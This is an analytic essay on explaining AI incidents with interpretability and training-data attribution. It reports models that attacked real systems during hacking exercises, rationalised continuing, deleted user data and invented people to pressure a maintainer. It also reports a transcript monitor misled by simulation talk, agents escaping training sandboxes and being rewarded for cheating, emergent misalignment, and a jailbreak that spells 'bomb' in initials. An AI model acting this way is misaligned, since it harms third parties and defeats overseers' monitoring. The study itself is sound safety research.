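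It showed a milder form of the same bias. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from its period of testing to be real, while the model itself had judged 31% to be real during the run. When questioned afterwards, it admitted at least some bias every time, which Mythos 5 was much less willing to do.

This was the model that stopped of its own accord, but replays suggest that this was luck. When replayed from the point where it recognised the company's name, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. When a fictitious name replaced the real one, it never stopped. Evidence that the company was real therefore made a difference, but usually not enough to stop the model. Anthropic can't say how long the attack would typically have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten turns, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100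 turns. But if whatever kept it going persisted from one turn to the next, it might never have stopped.

The researchers got much better results when they edited the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 also tried to abandon its exercise after accidentally breaking it, and tried seven more times later, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. The lack of a way out is a large part of why these two models ended up attacking strangers.

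In the original transcript, the NLA gave a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point, when the model had established that its internet access was real but kept producing reasons to continue. Otherwise, the white-box analysis of its reasoning found no hidden uncertainty and no unstated belief that the environment was real. This makes the Mythos 5 readings a little more credible, since the tools evidently don't find an unstated belief in every transcript. The comparison is loose, though, because the tools may work better on one model than another.

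The researchers also asked the internal model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 answers had a stable rationalisation signal. As a control, the researchers searched answers in which the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signal.

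Anthropic doesn't give the size of that control group, which matters because the signal is so rare. If it consisted of the 15 answers left over from the 225, the researchers would have had about a 48% chance of finding no signal even if rationalisation were just as common there. They would need around 60 answers with no signal for the difference to be convincing.

A larger control of the same kind still wouldn't rule out the innocent reading. An answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only paraphrases the text would not flag anything. A better comparison would be answers in which the model correctly argues that its target is simulated. The text would be much the same, but the model would have no contrary belief to hide.

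### An explanation without activations

Anthropic reports no activation readings for Opus 4.7, but its explanation of what that model did is the clearest of the three. After failing to find the flag in its intended target, a fictional company's chat application, Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded user records, read private data and deleted a user's account.

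Opus 4.7 wrote openly that the site was real. When the researchers asked, it said so 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it had permission to be there. It usually guessed that the organisers had come to some arrangement with the company. This suggests that its behaviour would change with evidence about whether it had permission, but not with evidence about whether the site was real.

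The replays supported this. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real site in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old left the rate at about 67%. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read pages. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

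Opus 4.7's belief about permission was still careless. In replays, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company, it conceded every time that nobody had. Anthropic therefore counts the behaviour as reckless, though the belief about permission did affect what Opus 4.7 did, and a shop or a bank could use that finding.

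### What the activations added

For Mythos 5, the replays had already shown that it read evidence in a biased way, that doubts about the simulation hardly affected its actions, and that a clear instruction worked only briefly. Anthropic could have dropped its July explanation on that evidence alone. The activations added a hint that Mythos 5 may have had doubts at particular moments in the original run when it expressed none, which no replay could have shown directly. This is the right kind of evidence for determining whether a model deceived itself or its readers, but there isn't enough of it here to decide.

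Anthropic's September account does well on the first two of the four requirements for an incident-level explanation, almost entirely through black-box work. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at stated rates, both in replays and in new simulated exercises, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. An automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour, so that rate is probably higher than it would be in a fixed environment. The researchers also found changes that stop the behaviour. They suspected that Mythos 5 continued mainly because it was already doing so, so they tested reminders at different distances, and the results matched what they would expect if that were true.

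The account fails the third requirement, to identify an internal state that changes the behaviour when someone alters it. Anthropic reports experiments that changed text (tool outputs, user messages and the model's written reasoning), but none that changed activations. When the internal model's reasoning was made to start with a statement that the environment was real, it stopped in every replay, against 14% with a neutral statement. This shows how the model behaves when the thought is written into its reasoning, but not whether an unwritten version was present in the original run or would have affected what the model did.

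In the missing experiment, researchers could find a direction in the activations that separates real from simulated environments, strengthen it at action 67 and see whether Mythos 5 stops uploading packages. They would also need the comparison with a random direction of the same strength. If the attacks continued despite the stronger signal that the environment was real, Mythos 5's hidden doubts would look irrelevant to what it did. If the attacks stopped, the doubts could matter, and researchers would next need to explain why they were too weak to stop the attacks during the incident.

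The white-box results, including the NLA readings, also don't predict Mythos 5's behavior better than a simpler explanation based only on the transcripts and replays. On that explanation, Mythos 5 keeps going unless the latest text plainly tells it to stop, and it explains away whatever gets in the way. Anthropic could have used the NLA readings to check whether Mythos 5 was easier to stop at the 44 actions where the NLA indicated that something was real, but it doesn't report such a comparison.

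A simple method also did well in Anthropic's test of its monitoring software. One of the monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because talk of a simulation in the model's reasoning persuaded it that nobody was getting hurt. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the chain of thought would have made the monitor less likely to catch the harm done by the internal research model, which it noticed largely because that model had written about it.

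Anthropic's researchers say that in practice they trust the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because people have the most experience interpreting them. They are less sure of the replays and the activation readings, which depend more on technical details. This ranking is odd, because the investigation began with too much trust in the chain of thought. Their caution is justified for the activation readings but seems excessive for the replays, especially where they compared two versions of the same situation and the rates differed by 50 points or more.

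### Before and after the incidents

Anthropic had known that its models could be reckless. The alignment assessment in its system card for Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanies the model, opened with a highlight on "rare, highly-capable reckless actions". In one such action, the model searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running processes. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of that card, lists white-box analyses of the model's internals among its contents. Anthropic again rated the overall alignment risk as low in the system card for Mythos 5.

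The system cards and the September assessment used white-box methods for different purposes. Before a release, researchers want to find out what a model might do, but they can only study the behaviour that their tests bring out, so reading activations doesn't help much with situations that nobody has thought to create. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. In September, it acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

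On 23 October Anthropic published a separate assessment of the AISI incident. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) sums up the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic described the PyPI incident less harshly, finding no attempt at concealment and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware in its reasoning of misleading anyone.

The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different kinds of dishonesty. The record of the AISI run shows that Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a maintainer. But the record isn't enough to establish that Mythos 5 lied in its chain of thought, because that depends on what the model believed at the time.

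Activations could also help resolve a dispute from the same incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Output that doesn't mention a test can't rule out the second explanation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. If researchers could weaken that suspicion inside the newer models and the good behaviour remained, the case for better training would be much stronger.

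So far, the activation readings of Anthropic's models come only from Anthropic. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check what the model wrote and did. METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks. It can talk to employees, who may share confidential information, and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic had said in July that METR would also be able to run the relevant models, which would let it repeat the replays. But Anthropic doesn't mention access to activations, which METR would need to check the NLA and T-lens results.

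The review of Anthropic's work that METR published on 20 October has a different subject. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a company-wide risk report. They worked only from that report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Järviniemi and colleagues are also sharing the transcripts from the AISI incident with METR, so METR will be able to compare Mythos 5's behaviour in two incidents where the model had been told different things about the internet.

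## Studies of the internal causes of recurring failures

The Mythos 5 break-in happened once, in a long and unusual transcript. Researchers can reproduce other failures with the right prompt, so they can study them for years, try many interventions and check each other's results. If interpretability can explain notorious behaviour, it should work best on these failures.

### Words that ChatGPT couldn't repeat

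In early 2023, ChatGPT failed to repeat certain strings. Asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An older GPT-3 model, asked to repeat "StreamerBot", replied "You're a jerk." In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported that each of these strings was a single token in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. They tried all 50,257 tokens and found about 133 that they called "truly weird". People now call them glitch tokens.

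Developers choose a model's vocabulary before training, often using different text from the text they train the model on. Many glitch tokens looked like Reddit usernames or scraps of code from online shops and games. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had left most of that material out of the training text, so these tokens hardly ever appeared in it. They called this a "possible, partial explanation".

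A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token it can read. In many models, training adjusts an embedding only when its token appears in the text, apart from a general pull towards zero. The embedding of an unseen token therefore stays near its starting value or shrinks, and later layers receive numbers they never learned to handle. Training also lowers the score of any token that is never the right next token, which would explain why a model can't write such a token even when it only has to copy it.

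In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) studied OLMo, an open model with public training data, and found that measurements of its token embeddings closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. The 2% of tokens that these measurements ranked as least trained included more than 90% of the tokens that the model was almost unable to produce.

Comparisons between models also support the explanation that faulty tokens result from a mismatch between vocabulary and training text. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from the text they trained the model on, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 faulty tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 178. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed their test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, which has the same basic vocabulary. These models differ in other ways too, but the mismatch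 predicts the pattern well.

If the token causes the failure, the model should handle the same letters correctly when they are encoded as different tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searched for such replacements in ten open models and fixed 85% of glitch tokens without breaking any normal ones. It did better than earlier repairs inside the model, such as *GlitchProber* (2024), which adjusts activations in the middle layers.

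The 85% figure includes many failures much milder than the famous ones. Tang and colleagues count a token as faulty if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its letters. By that definition, 17% of one Llama model's vocabulary is faulty. Land and Bartolo's stricter test usually flags 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Many of the tokens that Tang and colleagues repaired may therefore have had plenty of training.

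Under-training is a good explanation of why such tokens cause trouble, and it came mostly from embeddings and training counts, without tracing any computation through the layers. It explains why the model didn't say "StreamerBot", but not why it replied with an insult rather than something like "I don't know what you're talking about", which Rumbelow and Watkins often got when they tried the prompt again on the same model. The original ChatGPT failure can no longer be studied, because OpenAI had apparently patched it by 14 February 2023. Glitch tokens still occur, though, and Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

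### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

Many language models have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. In 2024 Transluce, a research lab, offered an explanation based on individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It had used AI to write a short description of what activates each of the model's 458,752 neurons. When the model got the comparison wrong, neurons associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks were active, and switching such neurons off could correct the answer. This explanation is appealing because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in the Bible.

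In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied the same model and proposed a different cause. The model got the comparison wrong every time when the prompt had the form "Q: … A:", and right every time when the question simply ended in "Answer:". Sandoval used activation patching on the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. Copying the layer 10 heads' output from the successful run into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction produced the error. Patching layer 9 or 11 had no useful effect.

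Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. But the software always selected the most probable token, so repeating one prompt 1,000 times is close to counting a single run 1,000 times. The number of different comparisons matters more, and Sandoval tried five. The model made the error on two of them, and the repair worked for 9.8 versus 9.11 but failed for 10.9 versus 10.11.

Sandoval also found that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, while the odd-numbered ones never worked. This is hard to believe without a replication, because the numbers are arbitrary labels and renumbering the heads would not change the model.

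*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a third explanation, for the similar error of rating 9.11 above 9.9. The model reads 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", then compares the last tokens, 11 and 9. This can't fully explain Llama's error, because Llama correctly rated 8.7 above 8.12 in both of Sandoval's formats. It also compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly when only the wording around the numbers changed.

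The model's activations may even contain the right answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) studied comparisons such as 5.7 × 10² with 580. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations identified the larger number fairly accurately, but the models themselves answered correctly only 50–70% of the time. If something similar happens with 9.11, the fault lies in how the model uses what it has computed, which would fit Sandoval's finding that the prompt format matters.

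These accounts could all be partly true. The tokens may make the mistake possible, associations with dates and verses may make it likely for particular numbers, and the format may determine how strongly those associations affect the answer. Nobody seems to have tested the accounts against each other on the same large set of comparisons, although the model is free to download and the error takes seconds to reproduce. Repairing one example is evidently not enough to find out why a model fails.

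### Tracing answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was offering to customers at the time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to one token of an answer and how they affected each other. It is meant to show the steps between question and answer, whereas an NLA describes a single state of the model.

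To make an attribution graph, the researchers train a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, here with 30 million features. They run it on a prompt and trace back from the chosen token to the features that raised its probability. They then drop the minor contributions and group the remaining features by meaning. The stand-in doesn't match the real model exactly, so the graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by strengthening or weakening the same features in Haiku itself.

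One graph helps explain why Haiku gives made-up answers. The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it answered that it couldn't find out. A group of "can't answer" features was active, apparently because they switch on by default in any conversation with a user. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin conversation, Haiku named a random sport.

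"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also examines a mistake that Claude 3.5 Haiku made without any interference from the researchers. Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features, which suppress Haiku's default of declining to answer, were weakly active, presumably because Karpathy's name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The familiar name therefore seems to have led Haiku to respond as if it could recall his papers.

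This comes close to an incident-level explanation because it covers one answer from a model in public use and explains why Haiku's output was a guess rather than an admission of ignorance. But the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal activity to change an answer, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

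They also studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a nonsense phrase and asked Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word, gave one sentence of instructions, then stopped and said it couldn't help.

The graph suggests that Haiku assembled the word "bomb" letter by letter without representing what it would spell. That explains why it didn't refuse at the start, but not why it continued once the word was in its reply. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that Haiku had failed to connect "bomb" with the request to make something. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature at that word, at ten times the level it later reached, Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the probability of a refusal to only about 6%.

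Features that mark the start of a new sentence seemed to help Haiku switch from complying to refusing. If so, a reply without full stops should give it fewer chances to refuse. The researchers added an instruction to avoid punctuation, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. This is a good test because it used a finding about the model's internals to predict the effect of a new prompt, which anyone could check without access to the activations.

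The graphs were less helpful in explaining why Haiku hadn't refused sooner. They show only active features, but a missing refusal may depend on inactive ones. They also treat attention patterns as fixed and don't explain how those patterns arose. When the researchers switched off the "new sentence" features and held attention fixed, Haiku refused directly, but when they let attention change as well, it carried on with the instructions.

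Another of their examples resembles the biased reasoning researchers later described in Mythos 5. Haiku needed a cosine it couldn't calculate, and the user suggested an answer. The graph showed Haiku working backwards from that answer to an intermediate step that would produce it, although its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation. Suppressing the features involved in this backward reasoning moved Haiku away from the false step. Changing the user's suggestion also consistently changed Haiku's conclusion, so a black-box test could have exposed the dependence on the suggestion, but not the backward step.

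Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. An experienced user can often get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, though testing it takes additional time. That is quick enough for an investigation, but an investigator can't switch to an easier incident if the graph makes no sense.

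### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. After fine-tuning on code with security holes, for instance, a model may give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. One version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

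Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and recorded the activity of 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and kept 1,000 from near the top.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 to see which ones made it misaligned, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
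4. They selected the ten features with the strongest effects and looked at the texts that activated them most.

The strongest of the ten features responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed such answers. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

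Researchers propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villainous or sarcastic character is likely to give bad car advice, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character, including its other traits. This explains why training on one narrow topic changes the model's behavior so broadly, which a description of the bad advice alone would not.

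When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the model still scored zero for misalignment on the usual test of behaviour, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active. With enough bad examples, the model also gave misaligned answers. A developer watching this feature would therefore have had a warning before the answers changed.

The toxic persona feature doesn't account for all of the bad behaviour, however. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase them. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of those mixtures.

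Wang and colleagues also note that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and could produce it at will, and only a short round of fine-tuning separated the two versions. A real product update may involve much longer training on many subjects, so many more features would change for reasons unrelated to the fault.

### Which features produced this reply?

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, two of the same researchers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), give two reasons for wanting a different method. The earlier method tests only the features that changed a lot during fine-tuning, because steering with all two million would take too much compute. The features that change most need not cause the bad behaviour, so the method may miss those that do. It also requires two closely related models, one with the fault and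 one without.

Their new method needs only the faulty model. They take a prompt that sometimes gets a bad reply and sometimes a good one, and sample one of each. For every feature they then estimate how much less likely the bad reply would have been if the feature had been at its average level. For a feature with direction d, the estimate at each token of the prompt is:

effect ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

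Here a is the model's activation and ā is the average activation over many prompts, so the second bracket measures how far the feature is above its usual level. The gradient g measures how a small change in the activation would alter the loss, the negative logarithm of the reply's probability. A feature scores highly only if it would make the reply more likely and was unusually active.

Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad reply by 0.2. The estimate is then 0.4, so returning the feature to its average would multiply the bad reply's probability by exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. If the estimate for the good reply is −0.1, the difference is 0.5, and the same change would cut the odds of the bad reply relative to the good one by about 40%. The estimate assumes the effect is linear, so it can be badly off for large changes. Dupre la Tour and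 Mossing therefore average it over many tokens and pairs of replies, then check the top 100 features by steering.

They tried this on 35 pairs of replies from a model with emergent misalignment, and on 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the top 100 features included more that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour than the top 100 ranked by change in activation.

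*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) independently supported the criticism of the older method. It repeated the before-and-after comparison on four open models and found that how much a feature had changed didn't predict how well it worked for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature that responds to attempts to turn an assistant evil made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

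That feature was exceptional. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 candidate features per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as manipulation or sarcasm, but only a fifth caused misalignment. In three of the models, the candidates led to misaligned answers 2–5% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.2% for randomly chosen features that had also changed. The descriptions were therefore useful for deciding which features to test.

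The researchers found that subtracting some of the features that best induced misalignment did not remove it from the fine-tuned models. A feature that can produce a behaviour is not necessarily what produced it in a particular model. Subtraction is the more relevant test for explaining an incident, because it starts from the model that misbehaved.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing found the same feature at the top of their lists for both misalignment and undesirable validation. They call it "provocative" because it responds to heated political argument and makes the model's answers inflammatory. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. This makes the feature less useful as an explanation of either failure, because if it can lead to both, something else must determine which one occurs.

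### Back to the original conversation

These studies identify mechanisms that can produce a class of bad answers, with better evidence for glitch tokens and emergent misalignment than for the 9.11 error. They don't establish that the same mechanism produced the answers in a conversation that made the news. For example, GPT-4o contains a feature for toxic characters, but this doesn't show that something similar was active when Bing's chatbot threatened its users. Bing's chatbot ran on a different model, and the long conversations that Microsoft blamed could have caused the threats through a different mechanism.

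The choice of model limits several of these findings. Lindsey and colleagues studied the version of Haiku that customers used, and the researchers who studied the 9.11 error used a Llama model that anyone can run. Land and Bartolo had to examine open models instead of ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues had access to GPT-4o, but they created the misaligned versions for their study.

OpenAI's methods would have suited the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering quite well, because the company had the versions from before and after the update and could have looked for features that had changed between them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's second case involves a similar fault, but they don't identify the model or connect it with that update.

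Their attribution method is also the best suited to a single incident, because it compares a bad reply with an acceptable reply to the same prompt. An investigator with the recorded conversation and the right model could sample the next reply several hundred times, sort the replies into bad and acceptable, and estimate which features favoured the bad ones. She could also check whether the same features favoured the original reply. Subtracting those features and sampling again would show whether the bad replies depended on them.

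This would be much harder for an incident as long as the Mythos 5 break-in. An attribution graph explains one token, so researchers would first have to decide where the model made the crucial choice. The model may also never have considered the most important option, such as stopping to ask for permission, and a graph of active features is poorly suited to explaining why a thought didn't occur.

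## Tracing a behaviour back to training

OpenAI's researchers knew where the "toxic persona" in their misaligned versions of GPT-4o came from because they had put bad advice into the fine-tuning data themselves. Investigators of a real incident don't start with that knowledge. They may find the features behind a bad reply and still not know how the model acquired them. Without knowing that, the developer may train the same fault into the next model.

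### The ideal experiment and its substitutes

Training-data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a behaviour. In the ideal experiment, researchers remove the suspected examples, retrain the model from the same starting point and compare the two models. The furniture shop could repeat its fine-tuning without the sarcastic employee's chats and count how many of 1,000 replays still end in an insult.

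Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data can behave a little differently. For comparison, the shop should therefore also train a version with the same number of randomly chosen chats removed. Examples can also be redundant. If 500 sarcastic chats together caused the insults, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Researchers therefore usually have to remove examples in groups, and they can't afford to retrain a large model for every group they might suspect.

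Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If a model has learned from n examples, removing one of them changes the loss on a particular reply by roughly:

change in loss ≈ (1 ÷ n) × g_reply · (H⁻¹ g_example)

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the reply's probability. Each g is a gradient, a list of how much the loss on that text would change if each weight changed slightly, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. If the result is 0.01, removing the example would multiply the reply's probability by exp(−0.01), or about 0.99. The estimate assumes that training had converged and that removing the example would barely change the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it or leave it out.

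Probe-based ranking compares activations instead of gradients. Researchers find a direction in the activations, called a probe, that represents the behaviour, and look for training examples that would push the model in that direction. Both methods only list examples that may have caused the behaviour, and researchers still have to test them by retraining.

### A fault that nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applied this approach to OLMo 2, an open model, and carried out the retraining. The fault in this case had arisen by accident, whereas researchers often test attribution methods on data they have deliberately poisoned.

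OLMo 2's developers released its training data and several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. One was saved just before a stage called direct preference optimization (DPO) and another just after. Each DPO example is a prompt with an accepted reply and a rejected reply, and training makes the accepted reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

Goodfire found that when certain harmful requests included an instruction about form, the earlier checkpoint refused them and the later one fulfilled them. For example, the later model would write a message spreading lies about a competitor if the user also set a 50-word limit. Without the limit, both checkpoints refused. The fault must therefore have appeared during DPO, which narrowed the search to 378,000 pairs of replies. An outsider couldn't have done this with ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers publish neither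 the checkpoints nor the data.

To build the probe, the researchers took 150 harmful requests that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one fulfilled. They fed both replies to the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each reply, and subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful reply. The mean of these 150 differences is the probe, v. They then calculated a similar difference, d, for every training pair by subtracting the rejected reply from the accepted one, and scored the pair by how closely the two directions matched:

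score = (v · d) ÷ (length of v × length of d)

A score of 1 means the pair pushes the model directly towards the fault, and −1 means it pushes the model directly away from it. Steering the earlier checkpoint with v made it fulfil harmful requests, but again only when the requests included an instruction about form. The probe had therefore captured this particular fault rather than a general willingness to obey.

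The highest-scoring pairs (up to 0.59) mostly involved harmful requests where the accepted reply complied and the rejected one refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In the lowest-scoring pair (−0.63), the accepted reply refused a request for exaggerated insults. The data therefore trained the model to comply with some objectionable requests and refuse others that were quite similar.

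Goodfire then changed the data and repeated the DPO stage from the earlier checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful replies by 63% on 120 prompts not used to build the probe. The model did no worse on tests of maths, following instructions and answering harmless questions. Swapping the accepted and rejected replies in the top-ranked pairs cut the rate by 78%, with a small loss in maths. The replies in the dataset came from 20 other language models, and removing the data from the worst four cut the rate by 84%.

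The 63% reduction from removing the 30,000 suspected pairs is the best measure of how much they contributed. Swapping the labels also gives the model thousands of new examples of refusing, and removing four source models takes out all the pairs they supplied, including ones unrelated to harmful requests. More than a third of the behaviour remained after the 30,000 pairs were removed, so either the ranking missed some of the responsible examples or many more examples each contributed a little.

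A simpler method also reduced the behaviour fairly well. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate how much more toxic each accepted reply was than the rejected one, and removed the pairs with the largest gaps. Using a gradient-based ranking to choose which pairs to remove reduced the behaviour too. Both methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but the probe did best when they removed 30,000.

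Ranking all the data cost about $30 in computing with the probe, $320 with the gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find suitable requests, the researchers tried 8,000 prompts, with and without the extra instruction, 100 times on each checkpoint. They had to generate and score 3.2 million replies.

This calculation explains a class of replies, but it should also work for a single conversation if the reply that made the news replaces the harmful replies and an acceptable one replaces the refusals. Goodfire compared individual prompts with training pairs in this way to see whether unknown faults would show up as clusters. One cluster of harmful requests matched pairs that taught compliance. Another matched pairs that taught refusal, although the trained model complied with those requests too. Similarity can therefore show which examples are relevant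 to a behaviour, but not which of them had the most influence on it.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

The agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI found similar behaviour in its training runs from May. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online through the internal store of software packages, failed, and happened to leave a file there.

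Four days later, another agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Agents began to find such notes on 13 May, and by 26 May some had used the store to get online, partly by using information in the notes. The research model behind most of the July attack was in training while all this was possible.

Agents sometimes earned rewards for cheating during training. One had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set one. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. These rewards could well have taught the model to break out of its environment when a task seemed impossible.

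OpenAI also went back over the chains of thought from millions of runs to see how common such behaviour had been. Its claims about training rest on several kinds of evidence:

| OpenAI's claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In May, agents with impossible tasks tried to break into the package store and left notes there | Logs |
| Some agents earned rewards by cheating | Training records |
| Cheating became more common over the training runs behind the attack | Later review of chains of thought |
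| Probing of infrastructure became more common during part of one run | Later review of chains of thought |
| Unauthorized communication stayed about as common, but serious cases rose sharply | Later review of chains of thought |
| Agents learned to improvise message boards because OpenAI had trained them with an official tool for working together | OpenAI's interpretation |

None of these claims is based on an experiment. OpenAI showed experimentally that the instructions and software around a model can greatly reduce its attacks on infrastructure, but this finding is not about the model's training.

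The rates could have risen because rewards reinforced the behaviour, but also because the model became better at finding security holes or met more broken tasks later in the run. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI could take a checkpoint from before 8 May and train one copy on the original tasks and another with the impossible tasks removed and no reward for the known cheats. If the second copy attacked infrastructure much less often in the same hacking test, it would be hard to doubt that rewards had reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI reports no retraining of this kind.

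In the nearest experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore lead it to attempt an attack like the one in July. But Anthropic deliberately encouraged the cheating and made the simulated systems easy to break into, so we can't infer from this result how much a few accidental rewards contributed to the behaviour of OpenAI's model.

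### Anthropic's search for the source of biased reasoning

Anthropic looked in its own training for the source of the biased reasoning it had found in Mythos 5 but could not identify a single root cause.

Anthropic first had AI classifiers search reinforcement learning episodes for a mild form of the problem, in which a model recognised a constraint, justified breaking it and then broke it. The classifiers flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. The rate for Mythos Preview fell from 4.1% to 2.1%, and in three other models it stayed between 2.4% and 2.9%. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model's excuse was that the tests wouldn't check whether it had kept to the constraint. Because the rates didn't rise, Anthropic concluded that its training wasn't obviously encouraging biased reasoning.

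That is a reasonable claim about training as a whole, but a few faulty tasks could keep rewarding the habit while the overall rate fell. A model could also learn to behave well on familiar tasks and still make excuses in a new situation. Anthropic adds that it is unclear how closely the mild form relates to what happened in the incident.

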